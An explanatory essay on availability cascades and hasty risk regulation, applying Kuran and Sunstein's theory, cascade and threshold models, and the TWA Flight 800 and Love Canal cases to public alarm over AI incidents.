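# AI Incidents, Availability Cascades and Hasty Regulation

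## What an availability cascade is and how to recognise one

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a claim about a risk seems more plausible the more people repeat it in public. Researchers studying health and environmental scares in the United States developed the idea to explain why governments spend heavily on some small dangers and neglect much larger ones. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI failures make vivid news and legislators feel pressure to respond.

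Suppose an AI system in a hospital recommends a fatal dose of a drug. The story leads the news for two weeks, other hospitals disclose near misses, and a legislature restricts medical AI before the end of the month. Whether this was an availability cascade and whether the law is likely to be bad are separate questions, and the legislature's speed and fear don't settle either one. The public alarm was a cascade only if people influenced one another, and millions of people can become frightened independently. Even a genuine cascade can lead to a law that was years overdue.

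An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm and classes near misses as "AI hazards". The wider definition is better for studying alarm, because a near miss can frighten people as much as an injury does. The paper also defines harm broadly, to include psychological injury, copyright violations and a company's financial losses. A rising count of incidents is therefore weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous, particularly without the exposure base, which is the amount of AI use needed to calculate a rate of harm.

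Salience is how prominent an issue is in public attention. It differs from worry, because someone may tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal and then not think about it again for a month.

### From a mental shortcut to a social process

The theory of availability cascades rests on the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described in *Availability* as judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of words in English text. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as with K first. Yet 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that first place was twice as common. Words that begin with K are easier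 to recall than words with K in third place.

The shortcut is less foolish than this makes it look. Frequent things usually are easier to remember, and only eight consonants are commoner in third place than in first. The experimenters drew their five from those eight, so the same habit would have served people well enough on most of the alphabet. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Tversky and Kahneman mention the driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident more likely, and the filmgoer who leaves a movie about accidental nuclear war with a raised estimate of the chance of one. (They offer these as things readers will have noticed in themselves, not as experimental results.)

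An availability error is a mistaken belief about a risk that comes from relying on prominent examples, and it can be an underestimate as easily as an overestimate. In one study of flood plains, managers treated the floods they had recently lived through as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. The same shortcut would lead people to worry too little about a technology that has not yet produced a disaster.

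In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein pointed out that the typical laboratory experiment on risk keeps its subjects from talking to each other. Individual psychology can explain why one person misjudges a risk, but it does not by itself explain why millions of people misjudge the same risk in the same direction within a few months. Kuran and Sunstein explain this with a feedback loop. An event makes a danger easy to picture, and people talk about it. The talk supplies more examples and more apparent agreement, which makes the danger even easier to picture, and more people join in.

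Two motives drive the loop. In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others appear to hold it, and set aside what they know themselves. In a reputational cascade, they voice a belief, or keep quiet about doubts, to win approval or avoid blame. In an example from Kuran and Sunstein, the second motive feeds the first. Two people say that a waste site is dangerous. A third has misgivings but agrees aloud, so as not to seem stupid or callous. A fourth hears three alarmed people and becomes sincerely alarmed herself, which she would not have done had the third spoken frankly. They may all be acting rationally, since it is often sensible for a person with little information to follow others, and for anyone to care about their reputation. But the agreement of these four people carries much less information than it seems to.

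As people who doubt a danger stop speaking up, evidence of safety becomes harder to find, so those who still doubt it begin to wonder what they have missed. Silence can hide a real danger in the same way if sounding worried makes people look foolish.

Many cascades are promoted by availability entrepreneurs, people or groups who deliberately draw attention to certain examples to advance an aim, selfish or not. Kuran and Sunstein give examples from both sides of politics. Companies publicise strikingly large damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits, and environmental groups invoke Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood beside an old chemical dump, to build support for tighter rules. Many of these campaigners, perhaps most, believe what they say, so their involvement in a scare is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

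Kuran and Sunstein argued that cascades of baseless claims create strong political pressure for wasteful or even harmful regulation. They proposed "circuit breakers" for Congress, the agencies and the courts, including peer review and cost-benefit analysis. They did not think every cascade does damage. A campaign can overcome what they call "public torpor" about a problem that people have long recognised in private but hesitated to raise, and a rush to act need not do harm if the risk is large and neglected and the remedy works. The word "cascade" therefore describes how a belief spread, and a belief that spread this way may still be true.

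Their evidence consists mainly of three episodes: Love Canal, the 1989 scare over Alar (a chemical that growers sprayed on apples), and the crash of TWA Flight 800. They chose these because they illustrate the theory well, and they admit in a footnote that they are exploiting their readers' own reliance on the availability heuristic. Cases picked this way may show that cascades happen, but not how often public alarm produces a bad law, since that would also require counting the alarms that produced good laws or no law at all.

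### TWA Flight 800

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800 crashed near Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Kuran and Sunstein use the crash to distinguish a cascade from many people becoming alarmed independently. In a cascade, some people's alarm frightens others, whose alarm then frightens more. When a disaster makes millions of people notice a danger at the same time, but nobody's alarm depends on anybody else's, there is no cascade, even if they all use the availability heuristic and their outcry produces a law.

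People who become alarmed independently can be just as mistaken as people in a cascade, since they have all seen the same pictures. But their alarm doesn't make others more alarmed, so it should fade as they forget the pictures, whereas a cascade can keep growing without any new event.

They class the reaction to Flight 800 as a quick cascade. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile. On July 25, eight days after the crash, President Clinton put Vice President Gore in charge of a commission on aviation and asked for its initial findings on security within 45 days, along with a plan to deploy machines that detect explosives (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1996). Without waiting for the commission, Clinton also announced preflight inspections of every cabin and cargo hold on flights to and from the United States. The commission announced its first recommendations on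 September 5, and Gore promised to ask Congress for $300 million for bomb-detection machines, according to Government Executive's *Aviation Safety Steps* (1996).

According to Kuran and Sunstein, the President had signed most of the recommendations into law within a month of the initial report. They put the direct cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year, and the full cost, including what consumers and producers paid, at more than $6 billion. They doubted that the measures would save any lives and thought they might cause some deaths, because more expensive and cumbersome flights lead travellers to drive, which is far more dangerous.

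There was no bomb. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, concluded in August 2000 that the mixture of fuel and air in the centre wing tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank.

The early suspicion about the crash was wrong, but it is less clear than Kuran and Sunstein suggest that it spread as a cascade. They write that officials seem not to have believed that terrorism was the cause and "simply pretended to take the claims seriously" in public. Yet when Clinton launched the commission's security review, he stressed that nobody knew why the plane had crashed and that a mechanical failure might call for its own safety measures. In September, Gore cited other grounds besides the crash, including plans by the defendants in the World Trade Center bombing to attack aircraft. Kuran and Sunstein cite no poll or dated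 series of statements to show that alarm spread from person to person, and the sudden death of 230 people is the kind of event that frightens millions of people independently.

The response was not plainly a waste, either. The crash was a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda, and the problem existed whether or not it had caused this crash. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1998), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, noted that terrorism had by then been ruled out as the cause, but also that the crash had helped draw national attention to the aviation system's vulnerabilities and that later hearings had revealed continuing weaknesses. The hijackers who took over four domestic flights on September 11, 2001, did not use bombs in the luggage, so explosives detectors would probably not have stopped them. The attacks therefore do not vindicate the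 particular measures of 1996, but they are evidence against treating aviation terrorism as a trivial risk that a false rumour had inflated.

### Four tests

Kuran and Sunstein supply no checklist, but their account implies four signs that an observer can look for. None is conclusive alone.

A cascade should leave concern higher than the new evidence warrants. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the public's assessment of a risk can change suddenly without any major change in the science. The test is what a well-informed person should have learned from the event. One crash of unknown cause was weak evidence about terrorism, and flying had been getting safer for decades. Between 1960 and 1995 the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation fell from 0.011 to 0.0005 per million aircraft miles. The test is harder to apply to AI, because we often don't know how much the systems are used, and the first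 failure of its kind may reveal more than the hundredth. Concern can also rise faster than the evidence because people had been ignoring earlier findings. Kuran and Sunstein observe that American opinion on second-hand smoke reversed within about 25 years, faster than the scientific evidence had accumulated.

In a cascade, people should also be responding to one another's statements more than to the event, and timing helps show whether they are. People differ in how closely they follow the news and whom they trust, so they join a cascade at different times, while independent reactions to a single shock should come at about the same time. Concern that keeps rising for weeks without a new incident looks like a cascade. It could also be ordinary learning if investigators are releasing new facts during that time, so one has to check whether the later stories contain findings or only reactions.

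When concern for reputation drives a cascade, some people will say different things in public and in private. Anonymous polls can reveal this, and Kuran and Sunstein recommend that policymakers pay special attention to them. A gap between what people say anonymously and what they say under their own names is good evidence of social pressure, though the pressure may be towards calm or towards alarm. Finding no gap doesn't rule out a cascade, because in a purely informational one everyone says what they believe, even though they may be wrong.

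Finally, alarm may persist after the first report is corrected. Kuran and Sunstein argue that a belief and the policies built on it can outlive the evidence that started them, because anyone who voices doubts loses popularity and has little chance of changing the conversation alone. This sign is more useful to historians than to legislators, because the correction may come after the government has acted. The finding on Flight 800's fuel tank came four years after the crash, but the government had acted within three months. Alarm can also persist for good reason. People who first worried about airport security because they thought a bomb had destroyed Flight 800 still had reason to worry about security after learning there was no bomb.

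## How one report becomes a widely held belief

Most people who hear about an AI failure hear about it from someone who has already reacted to it. Economists have modelled people who copy others because the others may know something, and a sociologist has modelled people who join in once enough others have. Neither model is about AI, and both leave out a great deal, but researchers can use them to calculate exactly what would otherwise be a matter of opinion, such as how often a crowd of sensible people will agree on something false.

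### Learning from what other people do

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagined people deciding one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has some private evidence and can see everyone's earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to follow the people ahead regardless of her own evidence.

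In a hypothetical case, hospitals decide in turn whether to suspend an AI tool that recommends drug doses. Before any checks, the tool is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each hospital runs a small private check that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and suspends the tool if it thinks the tool is more likely to be dangerous than safe. Hospitals can see who has suspended the tool but not what other hospitals' checks found.

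The first hospital has only its own check, so it follows that, and the others can work out from its choice what the check found. If the second hospital's check agrees, that hospital makes the same choice. If its check disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin. If the first two hospitals chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third follows its own check. But if both suspended the tool, the third will suspend it too, even if its own check found nothing wrong.

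This is the correct decision given what the third hospital knows. If the tool is dangerous, the chance of two suspensions is 0.595, the sum of 0.49 (both checks find the danger) and 0.105 (only the first does, and the coin comes up "suspend"). If the tool is safe, the chance is 0.195. Two suspensions therefore make danger about 75% likely. A reassuring check lowers that to about 57%, still more than half. Since the third hospital would have suspended the tool whatever its check found, the fourth hospital learns nothing from its choice. The fourth and every later hospital therefore face the same decision with the same information.

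The same arithmetic gives the chance that the hospitals settle on the right answer. If each hospital's private evidence is right with probability p, then after two decisions the probability that a correct cascade has begun is p(p + 1)/2, that a wrong one has begun is (2 − p)(1 − p)/2, and that neither has begun is p(1 − p). If there is no cascade, the next two hospitals are in the same position as the first two.

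| Hospitals that have decided | Cascade on the right choice | Cascade on the wrong choice | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.720 | 0.236 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.753 | 0.247 | under 0.001 |

In the long run, the hospitals as a group are right about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 70% each could have managed alone. Even if a thousand hospitals suspend the tool, their agreement rests on one or two checks. If 25 hospitals had published the results of their checks and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 98% of the time.

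The figure of a quarter assumes that a hospital with balanced evidence flips a coin. If it trusts its own check instead, the share of wrong cascades falls to about 16%. The share also depends on the quality of the evidence, and approaches half as the checks get closer to guesswork. The model also gives hospitals only two options, keeping or suspending the tool, so each choice reveals little about the hospital's check. A hospital that could restrict the tool to low-risk drugs would reveal more. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that people generally converge on the correct action when they can choose from a continuous range. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note in a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that learning from others can also pool information efficiently. So the model shows that sensible people can agree on something false, but its numbers are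 not estimates of how often the public does.

Oddly, a slightly better-informed first hospital can leave every hospital from the third onwards worse off. If the first hospital's check is slightly more reliable than the others, the second hospital defers to it at once, and the whole cascade is based on a single check. If it is slightly less reliable, the second hospital uses its own check and the later ones learn more. In the same way, a warning or reassurance from a famous AI researcher could lead a whole field to adopt a belief based on one person's evidence.

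News coverage probably makes this worse. Kuran and Sunstein point out that hearing one person's judgement repeatedly can have the same effect as hearing another person endorse it. Twenty articles based on the same press release look like twenty separate judgements, though together they provide no more evidence than a single article.

### Why good evidence can break a cascade

A belief that rests on so little evidence should be easy to overturn. During a false alarm, a newcomer who understands the situation thinks danger is about 75% likely, however many hospitals have suspended the tool, because only the suspensions that started the cascade carried any information. If a regulator then publishes a test that is right 95% of the time, and the tool passes, the probability of danger drops to about 14%. Even a hospital whose own check indicated danger would then put the probability at 27%, so every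 later hospital keeps the tool.

Even if the published test were no better than one hospital's check, the probability of danger would fall to 57%, and hospitals with reassuring checks would start acting on them again. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that public evidence weaker than a single person's private evidence can break a cascade, even after millions have joined it.

One possible example is a New Mexico village where 84 growers had a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. This fits the cascade model, but each family may simply have tried the corn and disliked it.

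Repeated public evidence makes a correct cascade more likely. When private evidence is right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade without any public reports. An average of one public report over the whole sequence raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. But weak evidence published before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it can make the first person's choice less informative to the next. Bikhchandani and colleagues suspect that sketchy early reports about the benefits of oat bran did more harm than good by setting off a fad. The first explanation of an AI failure is often sketchy too, and it comes out before most people have formed a view.

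Fragility can be harmful, because a misleading reassurance can end a correct alarm as easily as a good investigation can end a false one. The argument also depends on people trusting the new evidence. Kuran and Sunstein note that if a chemical industry spokesman releases data showing that a site is safe, listeners may suspect a cover-up and worry more. An AI company that publishes an investigation of its own product could easily have the same problem.

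### Why similar incidents can have opposite outcomes

People can also join in without learning anything from one another. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Its main example is a riot. A hundred people are standing in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two lead the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

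If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, someone still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, yet Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

The same could happen with news editors who each cover a chatbot's harmful advice only after a certain number of rivals have. Of two nearly identical incidents, one might produce a hundred articles and the other only one because an editor was on holiday. The amount of coverage is therefore poor evidence of how serious an incident was.

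Granovetter showed that chance alone can produce such differences. He imagined a city whose residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and drew crowds of 100 at random. About 37% of these crowds would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% would have one person willing to start and nobody willing to follow. About half the crowds would therefore end with at most one rioter, while a crowd that matched the city exactly would end with 100. A small change can also have a large effect when thresholds follow a bell curve. If the average is 25, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, but just above that point almost everyone joins.

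Real crowds are probably less sensitive to exact thresholds than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, objected that the people in Granovetter's model never make mistakes and will wait forever for their exact threshold to be reached. They simulated groups of 100 using his critical values, an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people occasionally acted too early, held back or dropped out, with an average error rate of 3%, almost all the unpredictability disappeared within 25 rounds and the groups converged on full participation. A few people acting early by mistake were enough to bridge the gaps between thresholds where the process would have stalled.

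In groups of ten, however, outcomes remained nearly as unpredictable with the errors as without them, even after 100 rounds. This suggests that luck matters more when a few editors or committee members decide whether a story goes any further than when millions of people have months to react. Another weakness of Granovetter's model as an explanation of AI alarms is that nobody knows the thresholds beforehand, and afterward one can find a set that fits almost any outcome.

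Kuran and Sunstein similarly argue that the same facts can support several stable patterns of opinion, which economists call multiple equilibria, and that early events may determine which one a society ends up in. They contrast nuclear power's wide acceptance in France with the fear of it in the United States, and American fears of industrial waste with the lack of concern about deer, even though 500,000 collisions between cars and deer killed 100 people in 1996. Neither comparison is conclusive, because France and the United States differ in many ways besides their history of alarm, and people may reasonably object more to a danger that a company has imposed on them than to one they meet on the road. But the examples make it hard to believe that public concern simply tracks the number of deaths.

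### Private doubt and public agreement

Kuran and Sunstein also describe people who misrepresent what they want or believe. They call it preference falsification when someone publicly expresses preferences that differ from her private ones, and knowledge falsification when she misrepresents her judgement of a risk. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless but warns of its dangers is falsifying knowledge. If he also backs an evacuation he considers pointless, he is falsifying a preference. Kuran and Sunstein don't mean either term as a criticism, and they note that it is often good for an ignorant person to go along with a meeting of experts.

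People have several reasons for doing this besides wanting to be liked. When nearly everyone is alarmed, agreeing spares a sceptic from having to justify himself at length. An official who suspects that a spill is harmless may also sound worried in case the public later decides that it was serious, which Kuran and Sunstein call "reputational insurance". A minister asked about an AI failure on the day it happens could make the same calculation.

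The hospital model shows what goes wrong among Kuran and Sunstein's four people at the waste site, A to D. D treats C's insincere agreement as the result of another check, though C would have agreed whatever he had found. D's alarm then adds to the pressure on the next person with doubts. Kuran and Sunstein argue that even people who know that others sometimes hide their real views may not discount what they hear by enough.

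The two motives can also conflict. In a variation, A, B and C are alarmed, but D is now a prominent newspaper columnist who says there is nothing to worry about. E and F both believe the majority. E says so, but F pretends to be calm because the columnist could damage her career. An engineer who worries about a product her employer is about to launch may well be in F's position. If enough people are, a society could dismiss a grave risk that many of its members privately recognise.

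Concern for reputation also explains why correcting the facts may not end a scare. Suppose 100 people have read a correction and believe it, but each will say so publicly only after someone else does. Nobody goes first, so to an outsider the alarm looks as strong as ever. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly distinguish conformity enforced by punishing dissent, which becomes more robust as more people join, from an informational cascade, which need not become harder to break.

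Alarm that outlasts a correction can be a sign of social pressure, although people who distrust the correction would behave the same way. If pressure is the cause, one open dissenter may do more to calm people than another report. Kuran and Sunstein cite an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked people to match the lengths of lines after his confederates had all given the same obviously wrong answer. A third of his subjects also answered wrongly, but far fewer did so when one confederate disagreed with the others.

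### What the experiments found

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the informational cascade with students and two urns. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b". The experimenters chose an urn at random, and each student in turn privately saw one ball from it, which pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Having heard the earlier guesses, the student then guessed which urn it was, and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in roughly seven in ten of the rounds where earlier guesses made one possible, and some led students to the wrong urn.

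So people do set aside their own evidence when the model implies that they should, at least most of the time. But the students knew exactly how reliable everyone's evidence was, which nobody knows about a news story. The result may also depend on the participants being students. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) ran a similar experiment with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade and found them better than students at judging the quality of the information in other people's choices. Experience may offer some protection, but interpreting other people's choices was part of these professionals' job, so the finding may not apply to people in other jobs.

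In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how a message changes as people retell it. Information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, passed from person to person in chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and the chains increasingly differed in what they reported. The perception of risk survived much better than the facts did, because people reshaped the message to fit what they already thought, which influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations of this process, small initial leanings tended to become more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

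For AI incidents, this suggests that someone who hears a story through a long chain of people may have a strong impression of danger but very little idea of what happened. Correcting a detail won't do much to change that impression if the person never heard the detail. The same mechanism could just as easily make a complacent group more complacent.

Dread seems to make people pass on more alarming accounts of a risk. Researchers have run similar chains of eight people, starting from balanced information about either nuclear power, which people tend to dread, or food additives, which they dread less. The messages became more negative as people passed them on, especially those about nuclear power. People who received more negative information saw more risk and wrote more negative messages, though knowing something about the subject weakened the effect. In some chains, the researchers showed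 people the original balanced information again, but this did little to reduce the bias.

Sunstein (2002) offers a possible explanation in *Probability Neglect*. He argues that people feeling a strong emotion concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. A balanced account of the facts mostly helps people judge the likelihood, so it may not affect the part of their judgement that fear has changed. If so, publishing accurate incident rates would calm a scare about AI-assisted weapons less than one about billing errors. Publishing them would still be worthwhile, since the chains also suggest that people who already know the subject are harder to sway.

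None of these experiments tested legislators, who may behave differently. The participants guessed which urn was in use or judged risks, but they did not have to decide whether a law would do more good than harm. Someone can think a technology dangerous and still oppose a particular bill. Legislators also have staff, can question experts, and debate opponents who have reason to look for weaknesses in the case, so they should depend less on rumour than the last person in a chain of ten. But some of their information comes from campaigners. Kuran and Sunstein describe a common pattern in which an interest group supplies members of Congress with information, the members hold hearings at which the group testifies, and journalists report the testimony.

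Incentives may matter even more. Anderson and Holt paid their students for being right, whereas a legislator can gain votes by agreeing with constituents who are wrong. She may support a bill because she shares the public's alarm, because she fears the voters, or because she has wanted such a law for years and now has enough support to pass it. Her vote would look the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires studying how particular laws came about.

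## Love Canal and the Superfund law

Love Canal is a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where buried chemical waste caused a national scare between 1978 and 1980. In December 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which funds the cleanup of old waste sites and makes the companies connected with them liable for the cost. Kuran and Sunstein treat Love Canal as their main example of a harmful availability cascade. They are largely right about how the fear spread. But the danger was more real than they suggest, and the law's liability rules, which critics blame for much of its expense, came from oil-spill legislation that predated the scare.

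### From a buried dump to a national scare

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled Love Canal, an abandoned trench, with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the city's Board of Education for $1. A school went up beside the dump, followed by more than 200 houses. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed. The same year, state officials identified it as a major source of an insecticide found in Lake Ontario fish. Local newspapers began to report burned children, nauseating smells and black sludge.

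Officials tested basements near the dump and found low levels of carcinogens. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this in early 1978 but judged the levels not threatening. In April the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, ordered a fence around the site because containers and pounds of chemicals lay exposed on the ground, according to *Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in the Love Canal Area* (1980), a draft study by Vianna, Polan and colleagues for the state health department.

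In June 1978 a local housewife, Lois Gibbs, read the newspaper stories and started going door to door with a petition. She became the episode's leading availability entrepreneur. According to Kuran and Sunstein, residents who missed the first meeting heard about it from their neighbours, and soon little groups everywhere were "talking and wondering and worrying." This is what an informational cascade would look like, although the neighbours were also comparing real test results, which the health department had given them without explanation. One mother of three sick children looked at hers, began to cry and asked whether she was going to die.

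In early August, Whalen declared a public health emergency. He told residents to stay out of their basements and not to eat from their gardens, and he tried to move pregnant women and children under two. This frightened the residents it left out. Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to the rest of them if it could hurt a two-year-old. President Carter declared a federal emergency within days, and New York's governor, Hugh Carey, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. Carey was in a close race for re-election, and residents were calling him a murderer to his face. If he had private doubts, he had strong reasons to hide them, so there may have been a reputational cascade too.

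Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon said that officials had overstated the danger, and Carey toned down his statements, but the fear kept growing. In early 1979 Congress heard about new studies reporting very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease. Gibbs's group carried a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. Federal officials also added to the alarm. Beck (1979) called the case one of the most appalling environmental tragedies in American history in *The Love Canal Tragedy*, an article for the EPA's own magazine.

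In January 1980 the Justice Department commissioned a study, which found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA had completed its peer review, and in May *The New York Times* put it on the front page. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage at the homeowners' association. The next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

The chromosome study was very weak. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* that it had no control group, that its subjects were volunteers, and that the laboratory knew whose samples it was examining. A later, better study compared 46 residents with people from a neighbouring area and found no difference. Meanwhile, a panel that Carey had appointed to review the science endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but hardly anyone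 noticed.

So there was probably a cascade, since alarm outlasted the corrections and much of it was a reaction to other people's alarm. The evidence for social pressure is weaker. Kuran and Sunstein rely mainly on Gibbs's memoirs and a book by a critic of environmental scares, and have no poll comparing what people said in public with what they believed. New test results also kept arriving throughout the two years, so some of the rising concern came from people learning about them, even if the studies were bad.

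### Whether the waste harmed anyone

Kuran and Sunstein write that the contamination, "assuming it occurred," has never been shown to pose a significant risk to anyone. They cite a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples from the evacuated area and elsewhere, which found no evidence of contamination.

Residents were exposed to chemicals from the dump, at least in the houses nearest to it. State officials tested basement air for chlorotoluene, a chemical that household products rarely contain. They found clear evidence of it in 33 of the 99 houses that backed onto the canal, and traces in only 4 of 256 houses farther away, according to Vianna and colleagues. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) reports that blood samples stored by the state since 1978 later showed higher levels of two industrial chemicals in the people who had lived closest. The case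 for moving the first families was therefore much stronger than the case for moving the 700 families who followed in 1980.

It is harder to say whether the chemicals made people ill. The most suggestive evidence concerns births. Vianna and colleagues compared houses on land that had once been pond or drainage channel with houses on dry land, reasoning that chemicals could have seeped along the old channels or that builders could have filled them with contaminated soil. Babies in the historically wet area were 2.2 times as likely as babies in upstate New York to weigh 2,500 grams or less at birth, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.23 to 3.63. Women there had 1.9 times as many miscarriages as expected, based on women in the dry area. Kuran and Sunstein say that later work thoroughly discredited the alarming figures Congress heard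 in 1979, which included miscarriages, but the state's own epidemiologists had also found more miscarriages than expected.

However, only 1 of the 65 babies born to families right beside the canal, where the contamination was worst, had a low birth weight. The researchers suggested that heavier exposure might cause miscarriage instead, but they admitted they had no direct evidence that the chemicals had caused anything.

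In 1984 Vianna and Polan published a fuller analysis of birth weights, which compared 174 births near the site with 443 in the rest of the neighbourhood and with all births in the state, according to Vrijheid (2000) in *Health Effects of Residence Near Hazardous Waste Landfill Sites*. Low birth weight was more common near the site, and the excess came from the years of active dumping, which ended in 1953. If the effect was real, most of the harm had occurred 25 years before the state declared its emergency. Another study, of 239 exposed and 707 unexposed children, found a threefold risk of low birth weight among homeowners' children but not among renters'. Neither study found an excess when it compared the whole neighbourhood with an outside group.

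In 1996 the state health department began following up 6,181 former residents whom it had interviewed between 1978 and 1982. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reported 725 deaths up to 1996, and a later cancer study by the same researchers reported 304 cases. The ratios in the table are the number of cases divided by the number expected from rates in New York State outside New York City, so 1.00 means no difference.

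| Outcome, 1978/79 to 1996 | Ratio to expected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from injury, including suicide | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| All cancers | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

These figures rule out a catastrophe on the scale residents feared. The excess of heart attacks disappeared when the researchers compared residents with the surrounding county, so it may reflect something about the region. Deaths from injury were still higher than expected, and among women they were nearly double the expected number. Gensburg and colleagues could not exclude a toxic effect on the nervous system, but they also suggested stress, which can lead to drinking, car crashes and suicide. If they are right about stress, the scare and the evacuation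 may have killed some of the people the evacuation was meant to protect. The excess of injury deaths could also be due to chance, because the study made so many comparisons.

The figures don't establish that the site was safe, either. The researchers had no measurements of individual exposure from before 1978, so they inferred it from where people had lived. They left out everyone who had died before the interviews, and the typical survivor was still under 50 in 1996. For kidney cancer, the data are compatible with a risk anywhere from below normal to two and a half times normal.

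The birth outcomes again look slightly worse than the cancer results. Austin and colleagues traced 1,799 live births to 980 of the women. Babies born at Love Canal before the relocation were significantly more likely to be premature than others in the state, and fewer of the children conceived there were boys. Birth defects were more common than expected among boys born from 1983 to 1996, but this could have been due to chance.

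Hardly anyone was satisfied with the follow-up. The Sun Journal (2004) reported that it had cost at least $3 million by then and that even some people working on it doubted it was worth the money. Gibbs's organisation, CHEJ, attacked the follow-up as a deliberate failure in *The Final White Wash at Love Canal*, while citing its findings on birth defects and on bladder and kidney cancer as proof of serious harm.

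Research on other dumps has found a similar pattern. Vrijheid's review includes a study of 590 sites in New York State that found 12% more birth defects among babies whose mothers lived within a mile. It also includes a later study of 643 sites there that found no association with two types of defect, and a national study of 1,281 Superfund priority sites that found no link with birth defects, low birth weight or infant deaths. *Hazardous waste and health impact*, a later review, quotes the World Health Organization's conclusion that the evidence on landfills is somewhat stronger for effects on births than for cancer, and too weak to establish a cause. Kuran and Sunstein are right that nobody has proved a significant risk at Love Canal. The best guess is that the waste did modest harm to some pregnancies, and that most residents who feared cancer had little reason to.

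### The bill that was already being written

The Superfund law was less hasty than might be expected from a legislature in a panic. Congress passed it 28 months after the first emergency, and much of it had been developed before the scare. Kuran and Sunstein themselves note that the EPA had been working on an ambitious law about contaminated sites before the publicity of 1978.

Two people who wrote the legislation give a slightly different account. In the EPA oral-history interview *Phil Cummings* (2005), a former Senate aide recalled that committees had been developing bills for a national oil-spill fund in every Congress since at least 1974, some of which also covered hazardous substances. "Then the news caught up with us," he said. Senator Edmund Muskie similarly told colleagues in 1979 that they had tried a combined oil and chemical bill the year before, according to the Congressional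 Record. One of the House bills began as a $200 million fund for oil spills, and a second committee added $100 million for chemical spills a year later, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Superfund Legislation*.

Thomas Jorling, the EPA official in charge of the agency's proposal, said in EPA's *Tom Jorling* (2005) that the drafting team did its work after the first waste sites had come to light and congressional hearings had begun. So the agency was already working on the problem, and Congress already had a model for the fund and the liability rules, but the plan to apply them to thousands of abandoned dumps seems to have taken shape along with the publicity.

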